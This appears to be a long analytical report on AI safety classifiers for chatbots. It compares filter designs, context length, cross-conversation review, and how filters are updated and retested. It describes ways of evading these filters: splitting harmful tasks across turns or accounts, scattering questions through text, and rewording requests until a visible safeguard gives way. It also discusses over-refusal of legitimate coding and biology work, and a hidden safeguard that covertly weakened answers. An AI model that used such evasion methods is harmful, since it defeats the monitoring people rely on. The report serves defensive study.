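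Harmless requests that span several subjects are a bigger problem. The clinic's staff might paste in the same list and ask for a letter warning patients about the herbal cure. That request mentions the same people and product, so it could also score 0.6 on both detectors. Any rule that uses only those two scores has to treat the two letters alike. A rule that flags such pairs of scores would keep flagging requests from people whose jobs cross subjects, such as a hospital's security team.

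A classifier that gives one verdict on the whole request can distinguish the letters because it can consider a letter's claims together with its recipient. Category-by-category detectors usually process the whole request too, but they aren't trained to classify that combination.

A single classifier can still miss harm that is spread over several parts. If its training set contains privacy violations and medical misinformation but no examples that combine them, the model may learn two separate patterns and miss a letter that contains both. It needs mixed examples, both harmful and harmless, which would also help category-by-category classifiers.

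In a cascade, a combined score of 0.84 could send the request to a judge instead of blocking it. The judge has to cover many subjects. If the screen sends each message only to a specialist in one subject, the specialist may miss the combination just as the detectors did.

### How much the classifier reads

A tutoring service might not allow its chatbot to write graded essays. A student could ask for possible arguments, then an outline, then a better version of each paragraph. Every request is ordinary tutoring, but by the end the chatbot has written the essay.

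A single classifier that reads one message at a time will miss harm spread over several messages. A set of category-specific classifiers can catch it if the classifier for the relevant category reads the whole conversation. If instead the single classifier reads the whole conversation and the category-specific ones read one message at a time, the single classifier has the advantage. The number of classifiers and the amount of text each one reads are separate choices, and the amount of text matters more when a task is divided across messages.

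| What the classifier reads | What it can connect | What the developer has to store |
|---|---|---|
| One message | Parts of that message | Nothing |
| A request and its answer | A disguised request and what it produced | Nothing after the answer |
| A conversation | Steps in one session | The conversation so far |
| An account's history | Steps in different sessions | Past conversations |
| Many accounts | Steps by people working together | Past conversations, and some way to link the accounts |

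Combining the scores of single messages is a poor substitute for reading the messages together. If every turn scores 0.1 and the developer treats the turns as independent, the combined score passes 0.8 on the sixteenth turn, so a filter with that threshold would flag a student who asked sixteen honest questions. But if the pieces of a harmful task look completely innocent, their scores may be near zero, and combining them would not reveal the harm. OpenAI's argument that a long cyberattack gives its filter many chances to catch it therefore works only if some of the turns look dangerous by themselves.

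Reading more also takes more computing power. In a conversation of 400 equally long turns, a classifier that reread everything at every turn would read 80,200 turns' worth of text instead of 400. Storing the results of earlier reading avoids most of this rereading, and Cunningham and colleagues used such caching to make their exchange classifier practical. A probe needs even less extra computation, because the main model's activations at each new token already reflect the earlier conversation.

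The same team's tests suggest that reading more of the conversation at once helps a classifier detect such harm. Some attacks on Anthropic's older pair of classifiers scattered the pieces of a question through a longer harmless text and had the model reassemble them. The input classifier received only the scattered pieces. An exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and response together, may still detect the attack because the reassembled question often becomes recognisable once the model starts to answer.

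The exchange classifier had about half the older pair's rate of high-risk vulnerabilities (0.009 versus 0.019 per thousand test queries), though luck could explain much of that difference. Cunningham and colleagues also counted four attacks on the older pair that got detailed answers to all eight test questions, and one on the exchange classifier. The four attacks took an average of 27 hours to find, and the one on the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

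Both systems covered the same weapons subjects, so the improvement can't have come from dividing harm into different categories. Some of it may have come from using a larger model to read the answers.

Splitting and disguising a request can also make the model's answers worse. When Claude Opus 4 answered graduate-level science questions in the formats that two such attacks used, its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. The wide gap between the two is a reason for concern, since attackers may find a format that reduces accuracy less.

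### Testing Fable 5 with divided tasks

One of Anthropic's tests of Fable 5's cybersecurity filter measured whether an attacker could get around it by dividing the work. The attacker was a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without the usual safety training. It had up to 400 turns to get the target model to complete a short cybersecurity task. Whenever the filter blocked it, it could return to an earlier point in the conversation or start again, so it could break the task into smaller pieces and keep trying. Anthropic reported these results:

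| Target model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 with its default safeguards | 73% |
| Opus 4.8 with its default safeguards | 57% |
| Fable 5 | 5% |

SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* gives more exact rates of 56.6% for Opus 4.8 and 5.4% for Fable 5. Anthropic had chosen tasks that models at about the level of Opus 4.7 could usually complete. Fable 5 is more capable than that, so its low score almost certainly comes from its safeguards. A detector for one type of danger can evidently stop most split-up tasks of that type.

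The test is weaker evidence that the classifier recognised how the parts fitted together. Fable 5's classifier has a wide safety margin and blocks many kinds of security work that the Opus models allow. A classifier that blocked every mention of security would have scored 0% without connecting the parts. Anthropic could separate the two explanations by running the same classifier twice at the same false-positive rate, once with the earlier turns and once with only the latest one.

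Anthropic argues that the remaining 5% doesn't show a significant weakness, because some of the tasks were dual use. The tasks were also mostly simple. According to SC Media, the company called them "not representative of real cyber usage", with some as basic as encrypting files on a remote server. It is therefore hard to predict from the 5% how the filter would handle a real attack, which would have many more suspicious-looking steps but also more places to hide them.

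#### What outside testers found

More direct evidence that the filter recognises patterns comes from 10a Labs, a company that spent about 20 hours trying and failing to get ransomware past the classifiers. According to Anthropic, the company found that the classifiers reacted both to risky keywords and to the broader pattern of an operation once enough of the pieces appeared together. This is one team's impression of one task, though, and there is no measurement of how many pieces it took.

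Other testers had some success. Trajectory Labs found a strategy that produced an exploit for a flaw in Firefox, but needed five days to adapt the strategy to the final version of the safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute got past the safeguards on single questions within hours and on some steps of longer tasks about two days later, but had not found a reliable way to complete a long task as of its interim results.

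In a public contest, people made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates took around 1,000 hours. They found two successful attacks, each specific to one of the simpler tasks, and no universal jailbreak. A private contest on Fable 5 itself received 2,000 submissions, none of them successful.

These contests provide weaker evidence about divided tasks than about other attacks. Contestants couldn't use the API, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they couldn't go back to an earlier point after a block, as Anthropic's automated attacker could. Having to start over after every block makes it much harder to learn which pieces get through. The public contest and most of the outside testing also targeted Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, not Fable 5 itself.

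### Pieces that are each allowed

In September 2026, Anthropic reran its automated test with a revised set of tasks and found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests to Fable 5.1, trying to reproduce exploits for publicly documented flaws. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but reported 11 possible breaks.

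Anthropic reviewed the eleven cases and concluded that one was permitted work, because the model had found and patched a flaw. In the other ten, the testers had split the task into defensive or educational requests, such as fixing a bug or explaining a type of flaw, each of which Anthropic's policy allows. The model never saw the target or the overall aim in these requests. When a request did state the aim, the safeguards blocked it.

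Six of the ten sessions produced no working exploit. In the other four, the testers got one only by having a less capable model supply the critical steps. In one of those four, they also spread some of the pieces over fresh conversations.

A classifier that read more of each conversation might not have helped, because the conversations didn't reveal the harmful aim. Blocking the individual pieces would mean refusing bug fixes and explanations to every programmer who asks. Neither a single classifier nor a set of category-specific ones solves this problem well, since the missing information isn't in the text they read.

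How much this matters depends on how much the pieces helped the testers. Anthropic expects less capable models to do about as well without Fable 5.1's help, in which case the testers gained very little. Running the weaker model alone on the same four tasks would test this.

#### The main model as a reader

The main model already reads the whole conversation, so it can act as another check. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5 without the extra safeguards, a simulated user asked for the components of a covert influence campaign one at a time, presenting each as a separate technical question. Mythos 5 declined the later requests, pointing to what the earlier ones had already put together. Reviewers said that reasoning about the conversation as a whole was the model's clearest strength across subjects.

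Its successor, Mythos 5.1, was less consistent. According to Anthropic, it sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes loosened a limit it had already set.

Tests of single messages can hide this kind of weakness, as they did with Fable 5's replies about self-harm. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.9% of single harmful requests about child safety, but it behaved appropriately throughout only 84% of longer conversations. If the model had an independent 0.1% chance of a mistake on each turn, a conversation would need about 174 turns to have a 16% chance of going wrong. The longer tests use a different grading rubric and simulated users who try to steer the model towards harm, so length alone doesn't explain the gap. With the claude.ai system prompt, the score for longer conversations rose to 100%.

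For Fable 5.1, Anthropic also built a test that more closely resembles a divided task. It has 16 scenarios about influence campaigns, with ten conversations for each. The simulated users reveal their intentions gradually, and many of their requests look like ordinary jobs, such as debugging code or editing text. The model fails if it gives partial help towards a harmful result, even if it refuses the last step. Developers could grade classifiers the same way, by checking whether the classifier stops the conversation before the useful parts are complete.

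### Review across conversations

A developer has to store conversations to connect pieces from different ones, but many businesses don't want an AI company to keep what their employees type. Some had arrangements under which Anthropic stored none of it. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* ended those arrangements for its most capable models from June 9, 2026. The company would keep all prompts and answers for 30 days on every platform that offered the models. Nothing changed for users of its consumer plans, because it already kept their data.

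Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will work. If each variation has a 1% chance of getting past a filter, sending 300 gives the attacker a 95% chance of at least one success, even though the filter performs well on individual messages, stopping 99% of them. A system that compares the messages can detect 300 near-copies from the same source, which almost no honest user would send. Espionage and extortion campaigns can likewise be detectable only across many requests.

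Storing the data creates a privacy risk even if nobody misuses it. Anthropic tries to limit the risk by letting employees read a conversation only if a system flags it for potential serious harm or the customer asks in writing. A small group of approved reviewers reads these conversations, using software that prevents copying and records every access. The company deletes the data after 30 days unless it is part of a safety investigation or the law requires keeping it. Deletion protects customers but limits how far back a review can go.

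Anthropic soon changed the arrangement. On September 1, in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), it announced a system, developed with help from more than 100 customers, that stores the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 without any retention, so Anthropic presumably gave up reviewing their stored traffic in the meantime. On November 23, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

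Customers have their own reason to want some monitoring. Anthropic says that attackers have stolen enterprise customers' login credentials, and that such theft is hard to detect without watching for abnormal behaviour. But if keeping each customer's data separate prevents reviewers from comparing records, they may miss a task that someone has spread over several companies' accounts.

OpenAI also runs automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations. It says it may act against an account for dual-use activity if it sees signs of malicious intent or a pattern of escalation, such as repeated attempts to chain exploits. It may then monitor the account more closely, apply stricter blocking, invite the user to apply for trusted access, or suspend the account. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's API can attach an identifier to each of their users, so that OpenAI can restrict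 one person without cutting off the business's other users.

OpenAI calls enforcement by account "a coarse tool" and accepts that its systems may flag some valuable defensive work. It reports no recall or false-positive rate for these reviews, but a hypothetical example shows why defenders are at risk of review. Suppose a developer reviews any account that gets five flags in a month, and two users each have 1,000 harmless exchanges that month. The filter wrongly flags 0.05% of an ordinary user's exchanges and 2% of a security researcher's. If the false alarms are independent, the ordinary user has about a 1 in 6,000 chance of a review. The researcher can expect 20 flags and will almost certainly be reviewed.

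Counting flags also doesn't catch a task whose pieces are all harmless, because none of them is flagged. A review system has to look at what the conversations were about. A bank of classifiers or a multi-label classifier can leave a record of scores by category, so a reviewer could notice an account with middling scores for privacy one week and fraud the next. A binary classifier leaves only a series of low scores. The human or model reviewer still has to read across categories to work out whether the pieces belong together.

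## The work of keeping filters up to date

A filter that works well at launch gets worse if its developer leaves it alone. Attackers find disguises that the classifiers were not trained on. The rules also change, sometimes because other companies' models have caught up. Every few months, a new main model replaces the last one and writes differently.

### The steps of an update

Anthropic's account of its August 2026 biology revision covers most of what an update involves. With the release and what comes after it, the steps are:

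1. Rewrite the policy, spelling out what to block and what to allow.
2. Ask specialists to look for mistakes in the new text.
3. Make harmful and harmless training examples that fit the text.
4. Retrain the classifier.
5. Test it again for misses and false alarms, including against fresh attacks.
6. Release it on every platform that offers the main model.
7. Watch complaints, reported jailbreaks and samples of traffic for new problems.

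Releasing an updated filter can also take time. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* gives August 6 as the new biology classifier's release date on the company's own apps and developer platform, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds "to follow". Until then, Fable 5 could answer a question on one platform while a fallback model answers the same question on another.

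Every design needs someone to rewrite the rules, consult specialists, release the result and watch it. The designs differ in the steps between:

| Design | New training data | What the developer retrains | What the developer retests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary classifier | For the changed subject | The whole model | Every category |
| Multi-label classifier | For the changed subject | The whole model, or one output | Every category, or the changed one and its neighbours |
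| Bank of detectors | For the changed subject | One detector | The changed category and its neighbours |
| Cascade | For the changed stage | That stage | Every subject that the stage handles, using the full cascade |
| Policy-conditioned, whole policy in one prompt | None | Nothing | Every rule in the prompt |
| Policy-conditioned, one rule per run | None | Nothing | The changed rule and its neighbours |

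The developer of a multi-label classifier can retrain all of its weights or only some of them. Training all the weights on new biology examples can change every score, including the one for harassment. If the developer freezes the shared weights and retrains only the small part that produces the biology score, the other scores stay exactly the same. But the new biology score can then use only what the shared weights already extract from a message, so the update won't help much if it depends on a distinction the model never learned.

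### Testing fourteen categories

A developer whose filter covers fourteen categories, as in Llama Guard's list, might keep a test set for each. If the filter is a single classifier, retraining it to detect fraud better could change how it classifies any content, so the developer has to run all fourteen test sets.

Retraining a separate fraud detector can't change what the other thirteen detectors do. The developer runs the fraud test set, plus the test set for each category that overlaps with fraud, because the old fraud detector may have been catching some requests in those categories.

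Fourteen categories make 91 possible pairs. Each overlapping pair gives two categories a neighbour, so the average number of neighbours is twice the number of overlapping pairs divided by 14:

| Overlapping pairs | Average neighbours per category | Test sets after changing one detector | Test sets after changing a single classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 14 |
| 7 | 1 | 2 | 14 |
| 21 | 3 | 4 | 14 |
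| 91 | 13 | 14 | 14 |

Suppose 21 pairs overlap and the developer revises each category once a year, at different times. The bank then needs 56 runs of a test set and the single classifier needs 196. If all 91 pairs overlapped, separate detectors would save nothing. (A developer could also save the changes up for one annual release, so that either design needs only fourteen runs, but urgent repairs can't wait for that.)

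Running a test set takes little computing power, so the number of runs matters mostly because of the staff time involved. Replaying old attacks is easy, but it doesn't show whether someone can find a new way past the retrained model. If the developer wants 100 hours of fresh human attacks on each category it retests, changing the single classifier requires 1,400 hours to cover all 14 categories, while changing a detector with three neighbours requires 400.

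More test sets also produce more false alarms. If each set has an independent 5% chance of showing a worrying drop through luck alone, the chance of at least one such drop is about 19% with four sets and 51% with fourteen. Somebody has to investigate each drop before the release.

New main models reduce this advantage. A developer with fourteen probes has to retrain all of them for each new model and run all fourteen test sets. The developer can reuse a classifier that reads only text, but should still check it on the new model's answers. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, Fable 5.1 on September 1 and Fable 5.2 on November 9, which would mean a full round of testing about every eleven weeks. Separate detectors save testing mainly on the revisions between releases.

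### From a hidden safeguard to a visible one

Anthropic made its first big change to Fable 5's filter within days of the launch. The model had come with a safeguard against helping people build frontier language models. It covered work such as pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and AI chip design, according to a system card passage that the programmer Willison (2026) quoted.

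When this safeguard detected such a request, Fable 5 still answered, but less effectively, and Anthropic didn't tell the user. The methods for weakening its answers included altering the prompt and adjusting the model's internal activations. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to the system card text that the blogger Zvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

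Researchers and developers objected to the hidden limits within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that critics thought a tool should either do what they asked or tell them it wouldn't. A hidden safeguard also makes false alarms much harder to correct, because a user who gets a poor answer has no reason to report the filter.

Anthropic apologised and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as cybersecurity and biology requests already did. Developers using the API would get a reason for each refusal.

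Making the safeguard visible affects the detector as well as what happens after a flag. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard has to be more robust because people can probe it. A user who sees every fallback can reword a request a little at a time until it gets through. A hidden safeguard doesn't give users that signal, so Anthropic had been able to target it more narrowly and keep false alarms rare.

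The company therefore warned, in a comment to Goldman, that users "may experience more false positives" while it refined the classifiers, but it didn't estimate how many. By September, Anthropic listed frontier AI development, biology and distillation as the three categories with its lowest false-positive rates. This suggests that the increase was small or that Anthropic had reversed much of it by then, though the rate could be lower than the cybersecurity classifier's and still be high.

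Flagged requests of this kind now go to Opus 5. Anthropic describes the scope as a narrow set of tasks, including distributed training infrastructure, chip design and low-level code for certain non-standard chips. These are ordinary engineering problems for people in these fields. A developer who added them to a binary harm classifier would have to label well-meant technical questions as harmful, and the classifier might then flag other programming questions more often. A separate classifier keeps this problem from affecting how other dangers are filtered, but programmers could still have harmless questions flagged.

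### A cyber repair that reached ordinary coding

On June 30, eighteen days after the export controls had led it to suspend Fable 5, Anthropic announced the next revision, a cyber classifier retrained to block the technique from the Amazon report. Anthropic said the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extremely strong.

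Anthropic didn't publish how much more often the new classifier flags harmless coding and debugging, but even a small increase can affect many people because these tasks are so common. Suppose 4 million of a service's 10 million messages are about ordinary coding, and a repair to the classifier raises the false-positive rate on them from 0.1% to 0.3%. That adds 8,000 false alarms. If attackers try the technique 100 times in the same period and the repair stops 99 of them, it blocks about 81 additional harmless requests for each attack it stops.

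Such a repair is worthwhile if letting an attempt through is more than 81 times as bad as blocking a harmless request. That would be easy to argue for a technique that unlocked serious attacks, but it is harder here because Anthropic had concluded that weaker models could do the same things, including produce the one exploit demonstration. The repair was probably also part of getting the controls lifted, which would have justified blocking even more harmless requests.

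Counting overlaps between categories of harm would not have predicted this side effect, because ordinary programming isn't a category of harm. A developer who retests a cyber detector therefore needs a large set of harmless code as well as the test sets for related harms. Because the detectors were separate, the repair couldn't make the biology filter stricter, but the separation didn't protect programmers from the side effect.

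Repeated repairs could make a filter steadily stricter. If each repair added 0.05 percentage points to the false-positive rate on coding requests and nobody removed the earlier ones, ten repairs would block one more in every 200 harmless coding requests. Retraining on harmless examples that resemble the blocked technique can limit this, but there is little time to collect them during an emergency.

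Anthropic has since tried to make these decisions more consistent. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a framework that scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- How much does it let the attacker do that other tools don't?
- How many different tasks does it work for?
- How much skill and effort does it take to use?
- How easily can other people find it?

For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic plans to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it has confirmed their severity. It also announced a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock and a programme through which outside researchers can submit cyber jailbreaks. The Amazon technique would presumably have scored low on the first question, so the framework alone might not have led to such a quick retraining.

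### Narrowing the biology filter

The August revision went in the opposite direction. Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution. After it retrained the classifier, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's tests across its products. Users could ask about lab results, symptoms and school biology with far fewer interruptions, and health professionals could get more help with clinical work.

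Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained restricted, and requests in those areas went to Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. It gave the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed after isolating toxic components of snake venom. Even with carefully written rules, a classifier that judges only the request can't easily distinguish that kind of research from an attempt to make a poison. For professional users in these fields, Anthropic is relying on vetting instead.

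The announcement gives no recall figure for the new classifier. Anthropic wrote only that it had verified that the classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. The 85% figure doesn't measure recall. Suppose the old filter sent 100,000 requests to the weaker model, of which 20 were harmful, and the new one sends 15,000. The reduction is 85% whether those 15,000 include all 20 harmful requests or only 10. In the second case, the new filter would miss half the harmful requests that the old one caught.

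It is also unclear which requests the 85% refers to. In August, Anthropic applied the figure to all biology-related fallbacks, but in September the company wrote in *Made with Fable 5.1* that the safeguards fired 85% less often for benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the narrower description is accurate, researchers may have seen much less improvement than the figure suggests.

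Smaller changes may happen without an announcement. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" one Wednesday in June and getting a downgrade. By the time the article came out, the same question got a normal answer. Anthropic may have adjusted the filter in between, or the classifier may give unstable verdicts on some messages. Either possibility makes outside testing harder. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* points out that Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time, so a score measured with them switched on may soon be out of date. Publishing a version number for each classifier would at least let testers know when to repeat their measurements.

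### What changed in Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic relaxed the cyber filter separately, with Fable 5.1 on September 1. It told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session than under Fable 5's previous safeguards.

Part of the 60% drop in interventions comes from a change in the rules. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5's filter often blocked. It still isn't allowed to look for them in compiled programs, because people who do that usually don't have the source code and are more likely to be attackers. Penetration testing and writing exploits also remain restricted. Anthropic describes the improvement as 60% fewer false positives, but an intervention that the old rules called for wasn't a mistake by the classifier. If 35 of every 100 old interventions were for work that the new rules allow, better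 detection would account for only 25 of the 60 that disappeared.

Anthropic published a recall check for this revision, though not for the biology one, and the near-perfect result rules out a large loss of recall on familiar attacks. But the score doesn't show how close any of the examples came to being missed, and the test doesn't include attacks that people have yet to invent.

The wait hurt Anthropic's business. Ordinary programmers had put up with the stricter classifier for two months when Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quoted Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, as saying that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

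Anthropic kept strong safeguards on both subjects with Fable 5.2 in November. On its help page for the Fable models, including 5.2, the company still gives August 6 as the date of the biology classifier's update and advises against using the models for professional biology research.

Some updates don't involve a classifier. To make distillation harder, Anthropic stopped letting new API accounts edit earlier parts of a conversation and still keep the record of Claude's thinking, because this combination had allowed people to extract that thinking. This software rule blocks that method for those accounts without affecting the false-positive rate, but Anthropic expects it to disrupt a few customers' integrations when it applies to everyone.

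### Updating a filter by editing its text

When a developer edits the rules that a policy-conditioned classifier reads, the change can take effect immediately. Anthropic's constitutions are written rules too, but a new one has no effect until Anthropic retrains the classifier.

This only works if the model follows the rules it is reading. *LPG* tested this with conversations that broke part of a policy. The researchers deleted only the rules each conversation broke, so the correct verdict became "safe". In a separate test, they reordered the rules, which shouldn't change the verdict.

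| Model | Verdicts that correctly became "safe" after the deletion | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, changed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, a general model | 64% | 75.6% | 72.8% |
| The same model with written reasoning | 82% | 77.3% | 77.7% |
| DynaGuard-8B, trained to apply written policies | 36% | 81.7% | 74.2% |

DynaGuard was the most accurate of the three when the rules were in their original order, but it was the worst at adjusting when a rule was deleted. Suppose a bank deletes a rule that made its chatbot refuse questions about cryptocurrency. If DynaGuard performed as it did in the test, it would still flag about 64 of every 100 questions that only the deleted rule had covered, and the bank would probably conclude that the edit hadn't gone live.

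The policies had some effect on the models. When the researchers removed every rule, all three classified nearly everything as safe. DynaGuard seems to use the presence of a policy as a signal to look for harm, then rely heavily on what it learned in training about which content is usually forbidden.

Its 7.4-point loss in the other test is a problem for anyone hoping to skip most of the retesting. If the order of the rules can change verdicts, so can inserting a new rule in the middle. The developer therefore has to retest every rule in the prompt, much as it would after retraining a single classifier, but it doesn't have to train anything.

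Better training may fix much of this. *SingGuard* attributes the problem to shortcuts that a classifier learns when the same content always has the same label. It therefore trains the model on the same content under several versions of the rules, with the label worked out again for each version. Some edits to the rules change the label and others don't, so the model can't do well without reading the rules. The training data for the classifier in *LPG* similarly gives every example a different list of rules. That classifier also has to name the rules that a message breaks, which makes it easier for a developer to see when a verdict is based on the wrong rule.

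Policy-conditioned classifiers have scored well in recent tests, but a high average across many policies doesn't show that a classifier will readily drop a rule it learned in training when the policy changes. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that scored an F1 of 88.2 on policies supplied at the time of use, just behind the 88.8 of a general model with 26 billion parameters. *Shieldstral* scored 91.3 on narrow categories, but the test used one fixed question per category, so it didn't measure the effect of editing a question. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) has a more suitable measure for image classifiers, which checks whether the verdict on the same image changes when the policy changes.

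A developer can avoid some of these problems by giving the model one rule per run. Deleting a rule always works, because the developer just stops running the model with it. Editing the fraud rule can't change the scores for the other thirteen categories, because the model's input for those stays the same. The developer can update each category separately, as with a bank of detectors, while using a single set of weights, but has to run the model fourteen times on each message.

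Narrowing a rule is still harder than deleting it. If a developer adds an exception for clinical questions to a rule about toxins, the classifier has to distinguish requests that the exception covers from those it doesn't. Before releasing the revised rule, the developer could test the classifier on questions that the old rule blocked but the exception should allow, and on dangerous requests worded as clinical questions, and count how many of each get through.
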